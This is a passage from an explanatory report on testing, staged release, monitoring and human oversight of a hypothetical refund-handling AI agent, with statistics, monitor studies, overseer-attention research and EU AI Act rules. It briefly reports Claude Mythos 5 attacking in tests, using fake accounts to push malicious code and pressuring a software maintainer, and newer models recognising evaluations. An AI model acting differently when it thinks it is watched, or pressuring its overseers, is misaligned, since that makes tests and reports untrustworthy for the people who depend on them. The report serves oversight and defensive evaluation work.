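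Good behavior is harder to interpret. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models attacked less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would also make these models safer in real use, but recognizing a test might not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

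The shop can investigate both questions with its own agent. To find out whether its sandbox is recognizable, it can mix 200 live transcripts with 200 from the sandbox, remove labels and dates, and ask the agent's model to sort them into live and sandbox. If the model gets about half right, it has no obvious clues. If it gets 95% right, its explanations will often identify the clues, such as customers who never make typing errors, and the shop can remove them.

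To find out whether recognizing a test changes the agent's behavior, the shop can run the same cases with and without a line saying that this is a test. About 30 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop in skipped identity checks from 4% to 2% would take more than 1,000 runs of each, and serious errors are far too rare to compare this way. A clear difference would be a warning that sandbox results may not hold with real customers. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they do hold, because the extra line would add no information for an agent that had already recognized the sandbox.

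## Staged release and continuous testing of the agent

Sandbox results may not hold with real customers, so the shop should hand over real work in steps, an approach called staged release. At each step the agent handles more cases or gains more authority. The shop decides beforehand which results would justify the next step and which would require moving the agent back.

### From proposals to full volume

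The refund agent's release could have four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Proposes a decision in all 20,000 monthly cases, while staff make the real one | At most 12 serious errors in a month | 13 or more serious errors |
| Small share | Handles 1,000 randomly chosen cases a month, with approval for refunds above $200 | Three months without a reason to go back | 4 serious errors in a month, or one leak of bank details |
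| Full volume | Handles every case, with approval for refunds above $200 | Six months of audits without a confirmed alarm | A confirmed alarm, or one leak |
| More authority | Gets one new permission, starting with proposals | The same evidence again, for that permission | The same reasons, for that permission |

One way to collect proposals is shadow testing. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends it for every significant release. The agent receives a copy of each real case, and the staff decide without seeing its proposal. Their decisions serve as a rough answer key. If the agent and the staff disagree in 3% of cases, someone has to check 600 cases a month. The shop should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may be wrong.

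The limit of 12 errors comes from the same arithmetic as the sandbox test. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would average 20 serious errors in 20,000 proposals, and would make 12 or fewer only 4% of the time.

Shadow testing can't show what happens after the agent acts. If the agent asks for a photo and the employee doesn't, nobody knows what the customer would have sent. The shop can learn some of this by letting the agent run real conversations while an overseer approves each payment. Agreement between the overseer and the agent is weaker evidence here, because the overseer sees the agent's answer before deciding.

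The approval rate can also be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who corrects every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent alone would get every query wrong. The shop should therefore count an error whenever the agent's original proposal was seriously wrong, even if the overseer fixed it. The count should also include proposals that were rejected or timed out.

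Jarmak cites one practitioner's suggestion to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports this number. For the refund agent, people would still be correcting the other 5%, or 1,000 cases a month. If even one in 50 of those corrections prevented a serious error, the agent would reach its limit for serious errors without review.

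The small-share stage is meant to detect large differences between the agent's proposals and its real work. Staff audit all 1,000 cases each month. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would have a 73% chance of making at least four serious errors in the first month and a 98% chance of doing so in at least one of the three months. Over the same three months, an agent at the limit would have about a 6% chance of being sent back unnecessarily. The rule often misses smaller differences, since an agent at twice the limit would have only a 37% chance of being sent back.

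A stricter rule that sent the agent back after any serious error would be impractical, because an agent exactly at the limit that handles 1,000 cases a month would make at least one such error in 63% of months. A leak of bank details is different because the shop's limit for leaks is so low that a single one is strong evidence of a fault.

The shop has to choose the 1,000 cases at random. If staff give the agent only the easy ones, a clean record will be weak evidence of how it handles the rest. The shop should also wait before counting the results, because a customer may not notice a wrong payment until the next card statement arrives.

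Increasing an agent's caseload requires different evidence from expanding its authority. A clean record on 1,000 random cases provides evidence about how the agent will handle the other 19,000, but little about how it would use permissions it has never had. Jarmak therefore recommends expanding authority one class of action at a time, noting that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords. Likewise, correct $50 refunds don't show that it can safely change a customer's delivery address.

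The shop may never collect enough evidence to justify giving the agent some permissions. If it gets ten requests a month for refunds above $5,000, collecting 2,995 of them would take about 25 years. Jarmak argues that irreversible actions with severe consequences should still require human approval, however many routine cases go well. This advice rests mainly on engineering judgment and experience, and Jarmak acknowledges that there is little evidence from agents in real use.

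### Changes that make evidence out of date

A good record applies only to the configuration of the agent that produced it. According to Jarmak, if the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes, the shop can no longer rely on that record alone. How much the shop has to retest depends on how many cases the change could affect.

| Change | Earlier evidence that no longer holds | What to retest |
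|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | All of it | 2,995 new sandbox cases, then proposals and a small share |
| Reworded prompt | Possibly all of it | 2,995 new sandbox cases, then a small share |
| New or altered tool | Results for cases that use the tool, and perhaps others | Many cases with the tool and some without it |
| New permission | Older results don't cover it | The new kind of action, starting with proposals |
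| Different mix of cases | The overall error rate | New kinds of case; recalculate the rate for the rest |

Retesting after a prompt change takes 2,995 runs, which cost about $300 at 10 cents each. The supply of fresh cases limits testing more than the cost does, because a month's 20,000 cases are enough for only six such tests. The shop can save money and cases by collecting small edits and releasing them together once a month.

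For a new tool, the shop can often test less. If a gift-card tool affects 2% of cases, the shop can sample those cases separately, as it did with the risky cases before release. About 300 clean runs with the tool show that these cases use up at most a fifth of the shop's limit, and the shop needs evidence that all other cases stay within the remaining four-fifths. It should also rerun some of those other cases, because a new tool's description may change how the model uses its other tools.

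A change in the mix of cases can push the error rate over the limit even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 0.3% of refunds on discounted orders and 0.05% of all others. If discounted orders make up 10% of cases, the overall rate is 0.75 in 1,000. If a sale raises their share to 30%, the rate rises to 1.25 in 1,000. The shop can calculate this without new runs if it already has good estimates of the error rate for each kind of case.

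Some changes happen without a new release. The provider may update the model under the same name, or the payment company may reword its error messages. The shop should ask for a fixed model version and record it in every log. An agent that keeps notes from one case to the next can also change gradually, because a mistaken note may affect every later case. Clearing the notes after each case prevents this. If the agent needs to keep them, the shop should save regular copies so that it can restore an earlier one.

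AWS recommends matching the amount of review to the risk of a change. Automated tests can clear minor changes, while experts and the managers responsible for the business should review any increase in the agent's autonomy. AWS warns that sending every change through the same process either delays trivial edits or lets serious ones through with little scrutiny. The principle is sensible, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk, because a prompt edit that looks minor may affect every case.

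### Checking the agent at work

Random audits are the most direct check. Each month an employee takes 500 finished cases at random and compares the payment with the order and the refund policy. If the serious error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 63%

If the error rate reaches 1%, the chance of finding at least one error in a month's audits is over 99%. But finding one error doesn't show that the rate has risen, because audits of an agent exactly at the limit would find at least one in 39% of months. If 3,000 audits over six months found no errors, they would support the original claim again, this time with real customers, as long as the agent and the mix of cases hadn't changed during that period.

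Most shops will also use an automatic monitor to flag suspicious cases. Reviewing only those cases can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose the monitor flags 400 cases a month, and reviewers find ten serious errors among them. They then check a random 500 of the 19,600 unflagged cases and find none. The upper bound on the serious error rate in the unflagged cases is still 0.6%, so the monitor could be missing up to 117 serious errors a month. Without the random checks, the shop could not estimate how many errors the monitor misses.

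Customer complaints cover every case and cost nothing to collect, but they are biased. A customer who receives $20 instead of $200 will probably complain, while one who receives too much may not.

Test tasks with known answers can reveal a sudden fault within hours. The shop opens its own customer accounts, places small orders and asks for refunds. If a change makes the agent skip the identity check in a fifth of cases, 20 test refund requests each morning have a 99% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. The shop must leave these tasks out of its error rate, since it chose them deliberately, and vary them so the agent can't easily recognize them. Planted errors are a separate exercise that tests the overseers.

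Scheduled sandbox reruns help locate the cause of a problem. Each month the shop runs the same version of the agent on the same set of cases. About 700 runs each time are usually enough to detect a fall in the ordinary success rate from 94% to 90%. If the sandbox results get worse even though the shop changed nothing, the provider may have altered the model. If only the live results get worse, the more likely causes are new kinds of case or a change in the live tools. AWS cautions that if nobody updates a test set, its scores can stay high while real failures go unnoticed, so the shop should also run the agent on a second set of recent cases each time.

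Drift tests check for changes in common features of the work, such as the share of partial refunds, the languages customers use or the number of tool calls per case. These changes are much easier to detect than changes in rare errors. With about 670 cases a day, a rise in partial refunds from 20% to 25% would be noticeable within a day or two. The shop would then know which cases to audit next, though the rise alone wouldn't show that the agent was making more mistakes.

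### A monitor that couldn't see the errors

A monitor can issue thousands of warnings without detecting a single error. Boston, Hanson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), using an AI system that checks company accounts. They generated 120 bundles of ten financial documents, each bundle for a different fictional manufacturer. Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each contained one deliberate error, such as a wrong total, a mismatched quantity or a date out of sequence. The errors ranged from obvious to barely noticeable. The researchers also made a clean version of each of those 100 bundles, for 220 runs in all.

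Boston and colleagues had expected variation in the monitors' warnings to reveal errors in the documents, but the pattern of the 10,453 warnings was the same whether or not the documents contained an error.

Two faults in how the system's parts were connected hid the errors, and the researchers knew about both beforehand. The system read every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it passed everything. Warnings about misread documents appeared in every run, and the deliberate errors made no difference to them. Ordinary variation between runs did not hide the errors, since even the busiest monitor issued nearly the same number of warnings every time, with a mean of 45.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

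The researchers also tried an automatic sorting rule, which set aside 10,210 less serious warnings and sent 243 to people. They present this as a 43-fold reduction in work. However, 220 of the 243 came from hidden files that the test software had mistakenly counted as documents, and the other 23 did not separate the runs with deliberate errors from the clean ones, so the rule didn't help anyone find those errors.

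Boston and colleagues conclude that developers should start monitoring early, because the first faults it reveals are in how the system's parts connect. The experiment supports this for one artificial system whose two faults affected every run in the same way. A fault that affected only long documents would probably have hidden only some of the errors. The researchers also predict that monitors will detect individual errors once developers repair the connections, but they haven't tested this.

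The refund shop can check its monitor the same way it checked its grader, by inserting known serious errors into transcripts of correct cases. If the number of warnings hardly changes, the monitor is missing these errors, and the engineers should first check whether it receives the payment records.

### Control charts and sequential tests

The shop needs a rule for deciding when the monthly count of errors found in audits is too high. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, compares each period's count with the range that chance alone would normally produce. The usual alarm level is three standard deviations above the average. With 500 audits a month and an error rate of 0.1%, the average is 0.5 errors a month and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the alarm goes off at three errors in one month.

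A control chart of this kind uses only the current month's errors, so two errors every month for a year would never set it off. A sequential test adds up the evidence across months. In a simple version, the shop adds each month's errors to a running total and subtracts one. The total is never allowed to fall below zero, because otherwise a year without errors would bring it down to −12, and a newly faulty agent could make many errors before the alarm went off.

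The table gives the average number of months until each alarm, starting from a total of zero:

| True serious error rate | Chart: 3 errors in one month | Running total reaches 2 | Running total reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a false alarm) | 70 | 46 | 174 |
| 0.2% | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A running total with an alarm at 2 flags every month that the chart flags, because three errors minus one is two. It also detects slower increases, such as two errors in each of two consecutive months, but it gives a false alarm about every four years instead of every six. Raising the alarm level to 3 makes false alarms much rarer but delays the response to a doubled rate.

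All three rules detect a tenfold increase quickly and a doubling slowly. If it takes eight months to notice that the rate has doubled, the agent will have made about 160 more serious errors than the limit allows, at a cost of $24,000. Auditing 2,000 cases a month, with an alarm at six errors in one month, would reduce the average delay in detecting a doubling to less than five months, with a false alarm about every five years. At five minutes a case, the audits would take 167 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

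The more things the shop monitors, the more false alarms it gets. If it keeps 20 independent charts, each with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one will go off falsely in about a quarter of months. Checks on single cases produce far more false alarms. Boston and colleagues set most of their statistical monitors to flag values more than two standard deviations from the average in the worrying direction, which happens by chance about 2.3% of the time. In 20,000 cases a month, each such check would flag about 460 normal ones.

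After an alarm, the shop can first restore human approval for the riskiest cases and audit another 1,000 recent cases. If the audit finds four or more serious errors, the shop treats the alarm as confirmed and moves the agent back a stage. An agent exactly at the limit would fail this second check only 2% of the time, while one with an error rate of 1% would fail it 99% of the time. After a leak of bank details, the shop should skip the second check and act at once.

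Going back often means restoring an earlier version of the agent. AWS suggests having the alarms trigger this automatically. It also suggests rehearsing it, because the first real attempt may otherwise run into missing permissions or a prompt that no longer fits the tools. But the old version may do just as badly if the cause is a wave of fraud or a fault in the payment system, and the provider may have withdrawn the old model. The shop therefore needs enough trained staff to handle cases without the agent for a while.

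### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on testing, but they apply in full only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring or credit scoring and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably in neither group.

*Article 9*, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, so a provider has to decide before testing what to measure and which result is acceptable. The article's rules on testing set no number of runs and no confidence level, so a provider can't tell from them whether, for example, 50 clean runs would be enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

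These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9, until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers did this partly because technical standards, which could eventually give more detailed instructions on testing, were delayed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 still stands for provisions without a date of their own.

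After release, *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, but these provisions don't specify how many cases to check. The European Commission's *Article 72* page places the duty in a chapter that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital laws, accordingly gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for AI in regulated products.

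The duty may have little practical effect before the postponed dates, because its purpose is to check continued compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

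The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risks calls for minimum levels of performance and an explicit decision on whether to release a system, based on thresholds for its risks and capabilities. Singapore's framework for AI agents adds continued testing after release, to check that an agent still works as expected and that changes in the model or its environment haven't affected it.

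Scientists, companies and government bodies from 13 countries contributed to a similar principle, called validated deployment, after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Under it, tests and release conditions should match an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. Developers should also have clear criteria for updating or withdrawing an agent and reassess it while it operates. The principle fits a staged release well, but it is not law.

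None of these provisions sets a sample size. A single number wouldn't suit every agent, since stricter limits take more runs. But regulators could require developers to state the failure rate they claim, the confidence level and the number of independent runs. Without such a rule, two companies can both say they tested against a threshold even if one has a hundred times as much evidence as the other. Huo and colleagues find that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that developers choose acceptable failure rates project by project.

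### Objections to testing with real customers

Critics can fairly object that a staged release experiments on people who came for a refund, but the small-share stage limits the damage. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would make about 10 serious errors a month in 1,000 cases, compared with 200 at full volume. Because staff audit every case at this stage, they can correct wrong payments without waiting for a complaint. They can't undo a leak of bank details, so the shop should put those details out of the agent's reach before it handles any live case. The shop should also tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent and let them ask for a person.

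Audits raise a privacy problem, because employees read conversations that customers may have thought were private. An auditor usually needs the order, the policy, the payment and the messages about the refund, but not the customer's full name or address. The shop can hide the rest, record who opens each case and delete the copies once the dispute period has passed. European data protection law still applies to personal data used in audits, and the AI Act does not replace it. Customers still lose some privacy, and a larger audit sample increases that loss.

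Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. At five minutes each, 500 audits take about 42 hours a month. At $30 an hour, that is $1,250, compared with the $3,000 the shop already accepts in monthly losses. The expense is easy to justify as protection against a tenfold increase in errors, which would cost an extra $27,000 a month, but harder to justify for catching a doubling, which would cost an extra $3,000 a month and may go unnoticed for most of a year even with the audits. A shop with only 500 cases a month might do better to keep approving refunds by hand.

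Companies may also use live testing as an excuse to release an agent too early. A manager under pressure can call the release a pilot, skip the sandbox and promise to fix problems as customers find them. Article 9 will rule this out for high-risk systems because it requires testing before release. The Act lets providers test such systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, but they need a testing plan, registration and the participants' consent.

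Most agents, including the shop's, have no such legal protection against a hasty release. The shop can give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from an early launch, and set an end date for each stage. If the shop doesn't have the required evidence by that date, the agent should go back to only making proposals.

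## Testing the human overseers during operation

Every stage of the release relies on people to notice the agent's mistakes, whether they approve refunds in advance or audit finished cases. If they click "Approve" without looking, they prevent no mistakes and the shop's error counts come out too low. The shop should therefore also test its overseers for as long as the agent is in use.

One reason to test human overseers during operation is that sandbox tests leave gaps. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Thorough testing of long tasks is also too expensive for most companies that use agents. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness has made reliable testing before release harder.

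Some failures will therefore first appear in live cases. Automatic limits can stop the ones that engineers foresaw, and human overseers have to catch the rest. But an agent that has passed demanding tests seldom fails, so its overseers stop looking for failures. Regular tests with known errors give them something to find and let the shop check whether they find it.

### Why overseers stop noticing

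*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for rare faults, a task people do badly. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

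Operators also lose skill. People recall knowledge less easily if they rarely use it, and a fault usually calls for unusual actions, so an operator may need the most skill after months without practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The refund shop could face the same problem in a few years, when none of its reviewers has ever decided a refund without the agent.

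Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One requests approval five times a day and the other 500 times. By the 300th harmless request, the second program's reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action too, so asking more often can provide less protection. The paper's results come from modeling, not from experiments on people.

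In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, security chief Tony Garcia says maybe 99% of what reviewers see from an AI system is fine, so they get used to approving it. At the refund shop, serious errors would be even rarer.

Approvals from tired overseers could also make later agents harder to oversee, because developers often train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training rewards such plans, and the next model produces more of them. Careful review then becomes even less likely, although no developer intended this. The loop is still a hypothesis, but the paper cites research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily.

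### How often people miss errors

Psychologists have measured how the rarity of targets affects visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

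*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar increases in misses for rare targets across many kinds of task. It explains that people mainly start to demand more evidence before they report a target, rather than getting worse at telling targets from other objects. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, perhaps because the task was relatively easy.

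Checking a refund means comparing records, so a study of people overseeing a coding agent is a closer match. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that automatic checks flagged, and one with a silent error that passed the checks. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent before accepting its work. In the first round, they fixed only 10 of the 36 silent errors.

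In 65 of the 71 silent-error tasks with a usable result, participants did more than run the required checks, but often nothing that could expose the error. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the tasks, participants tested a relevant risk and produced evidence of the error, but in five of those they didn't recognize it.

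Asking the participants how well they had done wouldn't have helped much to identify failures. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent error. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successes from failures either. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference may be time spent fixing the program.

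Two of every three programs in this study contained an error, so it shows how people miss plausible errors but not what happens when errors are rare. The shop's reviewers have to catch errors that are both plausible and rare.

### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A company can give overseers who miss the errors a break, move them to other work or retrain them.

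The refund shop would start by collecting realistic errors, the best source being the agent's own mistakes from development and from the stage when it only made proposals. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze 95 failed agent runs. The errors usually occurred early and were mostly wrong decisions or invented facts. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed.

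A good planted error has a similar clue. For example, the agent's summary might say that a customer returned two jackets, while the warehouse record shows one. If nothing the reviewer can see contradicts the agent, missing the error isn't evidence that the reviewer was inattentive. Some planted errors should come with a confident explanation, because an agent may defend its mistake or even pressure the reviewer, as Mythos 5 did to a software maintainer in the UK test.

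Software then adds each planted case to a random reviewer's queue at a random time. The reviewers know that the shop plants errors, but not when. Each planted case should be an altered copy of a finished one, with the customer's details replaced, so that no real customer is waiting for the outcome. It carries a hidden mark that makes the payment system reject it even if the reviewer approves it. Engineers should test this block in the sandbox first, because if it fails, a planted error that the reviewer misses would cause a real wrong payment. The mark also keeps planted cases out of the agent's error rate and any training data.

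The shop records catches, misses and false alarms (correct refunds that a reviewer rejects). If it didn't count false alarms, a reviewer who rejected every refund would get a perfect score.

Reviewers should learn the result immediately and, after a miss, see where the clue was. But the shop shouldn't send a message confirming each correct approval. Caruso and colleagues describe research in which people missed rare targets more often when they got feedback on every trial, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there led them to expect nothing.

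One miss is weak evidence, so the shop needs a rule for when to act. Suppose it acts when a reviewer misses at least two of ten planted errors. A reviewer who catches 95% of them would trigger the rule about 9% of the time, and one who catches 70% would trigger it about 85% of the time. The shop could first give the reviewer a break or a few days on other work, then retrain them if the misses continue.

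If several reviewers miss the same planted error, the cause may be a confusing screen or unclear instructions. Errors also vary a lot in difficulty. In the coding study, participants fixed the silent error 8% of the time on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. The shop should therefore compare reviewers only on errors of similar difficulty.

Planted errors give reviewers practice at spotting mistakes, but not at deciding cases themselves. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Each day, each reviewer could likewise decide five refund requests before seeing the agent's proposals.

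### Measuring the catch rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 refund cases a day. If the agent's serious error rate is exactly at the shop's limit of 0.1%, she sees a real serious error about once in ten working days. Planting two serious errors a day raises the share of cases with a serious error to about 2%.

If the overseer catches all 29 planted errors, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors like them. At two planted errors a day, the test takes 15 working days. Waiting for 29 real errors to reach her would take more than a year, and the shop might never hear about the ones she missed.

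As with agents, a strict test will reject many good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the test allows one miss, it needs 46 planted errors, and her chance of passing rises to 32%. The shop could get an answer faster by combining all its reviewers' results, but a good average could hide one person who approves everything.

The catch rate determines how much protection the reviewers add. If the agent makes 20 serious errors a month and people review every case, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors miss 2 a month, while reviewers who catch 50% miss 10.

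Airports already measure screeners' attention this way. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a system that projects recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. Screeners typically detect 80–90% of these fake threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

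The scores depend on how realistic the images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. In interviews, screeners gave the example of a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

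Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the fictional threats on average. Someone who spotted every unrealistic image and 82% of the others would get the same score, so the average could overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different source and isn't directly comparable, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on planted threats as proof that screeners will catch real ones.

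### Whether planting improves attention

The evidence that planted errors improve attention is weaker than the evidence that they can measure it. The most direct evidence that they improve it comes from four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which people searched for letters, such as a T among Ls. The researchers added trials with known targets, usually followed by feedback, and measured detection only on the ordinary trials.

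Planting targets improved detection in all four experiments. In the fourth, with 81 people, the detection rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. The benefit didn't depend on feedback, which suggests that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still seemed useful, especially for the kind of target the researchers planted less often.

The improvement didn't extend to targets the researchers never planted. When people searched for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain this. If refund reviewers behave the same way, planting only wrong amounts won't help them notice payments to the wrong account. The shop should therefore plant every kind of serious error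 it knows about, though this may still not prepare reviewers for a new kind of fraud.

The experiments also used far more planted targets than the shop would. In the first one, 10% of the ordinary trials contained a target, and the researchers added one planted target for every five ordinary trials. At that ratio, a reviewer who checks 100 refunds a day would get 20 planted errors. With only two a day, serious errors, including the planted ones, would still be much rarer than the 10% target rate in the experiment's ordinary trials. The results therefore don't show that two a day would improve detection.

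Other studies had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. These bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check the images. That is a demanding comparison, since having a second person check the images adds much more work than inserting a few test cases.

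Becker and colleagues report that threat detection rose at airports that adopted fictional images, compared with airports that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the system's performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large the gain is or what caused it.

None of these studies shows that the benefit lasts for days or weeks. Becker and colleagues measured it while planted targets were still appearing. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets carried over into later blocks of the same task.

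In the coding study, any effect of a visible failure seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the overall success rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the pattern could be misleading. If attention does fade that fast, two planted errors among 100 refunds would help for only a few cases a day.

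Feedback on completed work may have a longer effect. After the first round, participants in the coding study saw how their three programs had done. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, or 51%, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better aimed and they recognized more of the errors. The study had no comparison group that went without the results, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

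### Objections and replies

Planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the scores to decide pay or dismissals. The shop can tell reviewers about the tests before they begin, limit who sees individual results and delete those results after a few months. It can't eliminate the problem, because it has to know who missed the errors to send them for a break or retraining.

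Reviewers also have a reason to game the test if their scores affect their jobs. They might warn each other about a planted case or reject anything slightly odd. Using each planted case once makes warnings much less useful, and counting false alarms shows who is being too cautious. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of refunds delays about five honest customers a day.

Planted errors that reviewers can recognize are harder to deal with, as the airport study shows. The shop can test for this the same way it tested whether its sandbox was recognizable, by mixing 50 planted errors with 50 real ones the agent made earlier and asking experienced employees to tell them apart.

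Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. The shop's planted errors would outnumber real ones by about 20 to 1, so a reviewer who thought they were real would badly overestimate the agent's error rate. Telling the reviewer right away that an error was planted avoids this, but it might reduce the benefit if planted errors work by making real ones seem more common.

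The added workload depends on what the shop wants to achieve. At five minutes a case and wages of $30 an hour, two planted errors a day take ten minutes and cost $5, which is cheap for a measurement. Matching the ratio in Becker's first experiment would require twenty a day, which would take 100 minutes and cost $50. That is hard to justify without evidence that it would also work for refunds.

People may also dislike the interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems without features meant to reduce overreliance. A company can make such tests part of an employee's job, as airports do. The problem is harder to solve for a consumer product whose user is also its overseer, because an annoyed user can switch to a product that asks fewer questions.

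Some agents work too fast for anyone to review. Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer makes decisions faster and considers more factors than people can, they can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable. Planting errors can show how many cases reviewers can check properly, though it doesn't solve this problem. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors at 100 cases a day and 50% at 300, the shop has to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or rely on automatic limits.

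Garcia is building AI agents that review other agents' work and select what a person should inspect. People then see fewer cases, but the selecting agent may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. The shop should therefore plant some errors before this selection to measure how many reach a person.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue against expecting better-trained models to make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training based on users' preferences can't be trusted to produce them if tired users prefer answers that discourage scrutiny. Planted errors could also help developers filter training data. If a reviewer missed most of the planted errors one afternoon, the developer could leave out that afternoon's approvals.

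### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint its text in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior
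- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The oversight measures in Article 14 must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For certain systems that identify people, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Like Article 9, Article 14 doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover an ordinary refund agent.

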